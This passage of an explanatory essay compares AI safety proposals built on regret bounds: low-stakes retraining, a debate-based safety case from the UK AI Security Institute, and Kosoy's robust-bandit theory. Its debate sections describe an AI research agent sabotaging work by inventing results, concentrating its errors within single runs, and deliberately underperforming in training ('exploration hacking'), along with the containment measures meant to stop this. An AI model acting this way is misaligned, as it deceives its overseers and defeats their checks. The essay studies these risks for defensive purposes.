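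Harm can also build up in small steps. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small ones. People could still lose control if they don't understand what the small changes add up to. The formula includes this harm if Uₜ reflects it, but if supervisors score 10,000 slightly harmful steps as harmless, the recorded regret is zero.

### A safety case based on debate

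Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to supply the missing training signal. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, they outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their case is for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and is slightly better than people at this work. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

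The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Judges don't have to check the whole answer, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a point that a person could settle. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
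2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The regret bound connects the second claim to the third and fourth. With a perfect training signal, the system could come within order rk√T of an aligned one. A signal that is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases can lose up to r each time, so Buhl and colleagues give the bound as order

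$$r\,k\,\sqrt T+r\,\varepsilon'\,T.$$

The second term grows linearly with T. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, it overtakes the first after about 100 million decisions, ignoring constants. After that, more experience hardly helps, and the average gap stays near 1% of r. Making the system safer than that requires a better judge or lower stakes.

Buhl and colleagues lower the stakes by restricting what the agent can do. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre, so the agent can't easily continue a plan from one run to the next. A second copy of the agent talks to the researchers but can't run code. The questions are about AI research and exclude value judgements, on which Buhl and colleagues expect people to be more biased.

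Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions sabotage would require, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run. They assume that the agent chooses its remaining errors to do the most damage. A low average error rate is not enough for this argument. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and has an error rate of 1% over 1,000 runs. It could make all 100,000 errors in ten runs, so that every action in those runs is bad. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, a stronger requirement much like interval regret.

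Each finished paper also goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, one in 1,000 false papers would pass three debates. But a false paper that exploits a bias in the judge may pass every time.

### Models that hold back, and judges who err

The error bound holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model tries, so a model can avoid learning to use a winning argument by never trying it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Bandit algorithms such as Exp3 don't have this problem because they draw actions at random and so try all of them, but in debate training the model itself produces the arguments and can withhold some.

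Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, but they suggest some tests. Engineers could freeze one debater and train the other against it for longer. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They could also take many answers from a model they trust and keep the best, to estimate how much reward the main model is missing. This is narrower than detecting bad intentions, since it only requires showing that the model isn't passing up much reward. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of AISI's research agenda, covers the same problem of models strategically withholding capabilities, along with tests of debate and other oversight methods.

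Debate can also reach the wrong answer even when both sides try their best. A dishonest debater may build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. To prevent this, the sketch relies on prover–estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. If small changes in those probabilities would change the conclusion, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. A debater can still define a word differently in different parts of an argument. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail.

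Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. It also doesn't cover high-stakes uses, where retraining comes too late. They hope companies can use such a system for safety research while the stakes are still low, and that the results will help with more dangerous systems.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Christiano and the institute start from the way companies already train models. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents first, and delegative reinforcement learning is one part of that theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares the theory's intended role to that of cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't help someone who uses a birthday as a password, but engineers can use it to see which assumptions they have to check.

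Kosoy asks for regret bounds because a Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds it considers possible, while people live in only one. A regret bound that holds in every world of a class covers the real world if that world belongs to the class. The bound also shows how quickly an agent can learn, which designers need to know to judge whether the available data are enough for an AI that is supposed to learn what its users value.

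However, the real world probably isn't in the agent's hypothesis class. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and perhaps others like it. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Other agents cause a similar problem. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation ever ends.

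Kosoy's solution, called infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, and does not specify which one applies. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

Suppose a program picks one of two suppliers each day. According to one hypothesis, supplier A's chance of delivering on time is between 60% and 90% and can change daily for unknown reasons, while supplier B's is always 70%. The worst case for A is 60%, so the program should choose B.

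Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turns this into a learning problem, later renamed robust bandits. The learner has a class of such hypotheses and doesn't know which is true. In each round it chooses an action x, and an adversary picks any distribution P from the set h\*(x) that the true hypothesis allows. The learner then sees an outcome y and receives a reward u(x, y). Its regret is

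$$T\,\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[u(x,y)]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This compares the learner with the best reward that anyone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the example, that reward is 0.7 per day. Over 1,000 days, a program that always chooses B has no regret, even if A would have delivered on time 900 times. This standard is lower than the reward of the best fixed action in hindsight, so the learner may be able to meet it even with infinitely many actions.

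### Which robust bandits can a computer solve?

Early results on robust bandits showed that low regret was possible but not that a computer could achieve it in reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems. In this class, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, if the outcome is the time and money that a repair takes, a hypothesis could fix a weighted sum of the two averages for each action and let the adversary choose the split between them.

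The learner keeps an ellipsoid as its guess about which average outcomes the adversary can produce. The ellipsoid starts small, so the worst case may look better than it is. The learner picks the action with the best apparent worst case and repeats it for a while. If the average outcome fits the guess, the reward is about as good as expected. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with log T.

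In the simplest version, the learner repeats each action in blocks of n rounds. Chance shifts the average outcome by about 1/√n, so a block without surprises loses about √n, while a block with a surprise can lose about n. Over T rounds, the regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, up to logarithms, and the best n gives T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly contradict the guess. This reduces the regret to the best possible rate, order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the authors' notes.

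The equations must not allow a set of averages that barely touches the edge of the ball of outcomes, and the bound gets worse as they approach this case. Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for the very natural case where outcomes lie in a simplex, the shape formed by the probabilities of a finite list of events. The problem is also NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope or the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, even someone who knows the true hypothesis can't find the best action efficiently, unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

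### How far is this from real systems?

A linear bandit is very different from a language model, and its actions have no lasting effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for a broader framework that includes some reinforcement learning, but it doesn't address computing time. The research effort is also small. Kosoy's funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two people who had spent about $400,000 in the past year.

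Some critics doubt that the theory will ever apply to the systems that matter. They argue that an AI that can invent new scientific concepts has to search for them in a goal-directed way, and that this search may produce unintended goals. Proving a regret bound for such a system would then require solving that problem first. Defenders reply that any learning algorithm that works well must have low regret relative to some natural prior, so deep learning already satisfies such bounds and the task is to find out which ones. They may be right, but the bounds can't support a safety argument until someone finds them.

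Even a simple world without traps can take a very long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a terminal that pays a reward only after the correct password is entered. A 20-bit password contains very little information, but an agent needs about half a million attempts on average to guess it. So no general bound can guarantee that simple worlds are quick to learn.

Traps are a more serious obstacle, because they prevent any agent from having sublinear regret in every computable world. Delegation is Kosoy's best-developed answer, and it needs an advisor who knows where the traps are. Another idea is to start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover more. The agent would then compete only with policies it could have found safely.

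Critics object that civilisation avoids dangers such as nuclear war by reasoning about them, and that an agent should do the same with a good prior instead of seeking guarantees for a whole class of worlds. Defenders answer that people's success at this also needs explaining. They suspect the real world is favourable in some way that usually lets people learn enough about a trap before they reach it, but nobody has turned this into a satisfactory assumption.

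### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | Of the world | Of the supervisor | Of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes retraining | No few decisions do much harm before retraining | Correct scores, even in new situations | Low regret in practice, without a proof |
| Debate safety case | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate | No systematic errors on the points that debates come down to | Near-equilibrium play, with no strategies held back |
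| Learning-theoretic agenda | Some hypothesis is true as far as it goes, and traps are absent or avoidable | Advice about traps, and evidence of what users value | A proven regret bound and a feasible running time |

A company can do the most about the first column. It can cap the size of an order, disconnect a datacentre or retrain more often, and outsiders can check that it has done so. It can test supervisors on questions with known answers, but the proposals also need supervisors to be right on questions whose answers aren't known. Proofs about the learner currently exist only for very small problems, so a company that uses a large model has to do without them.
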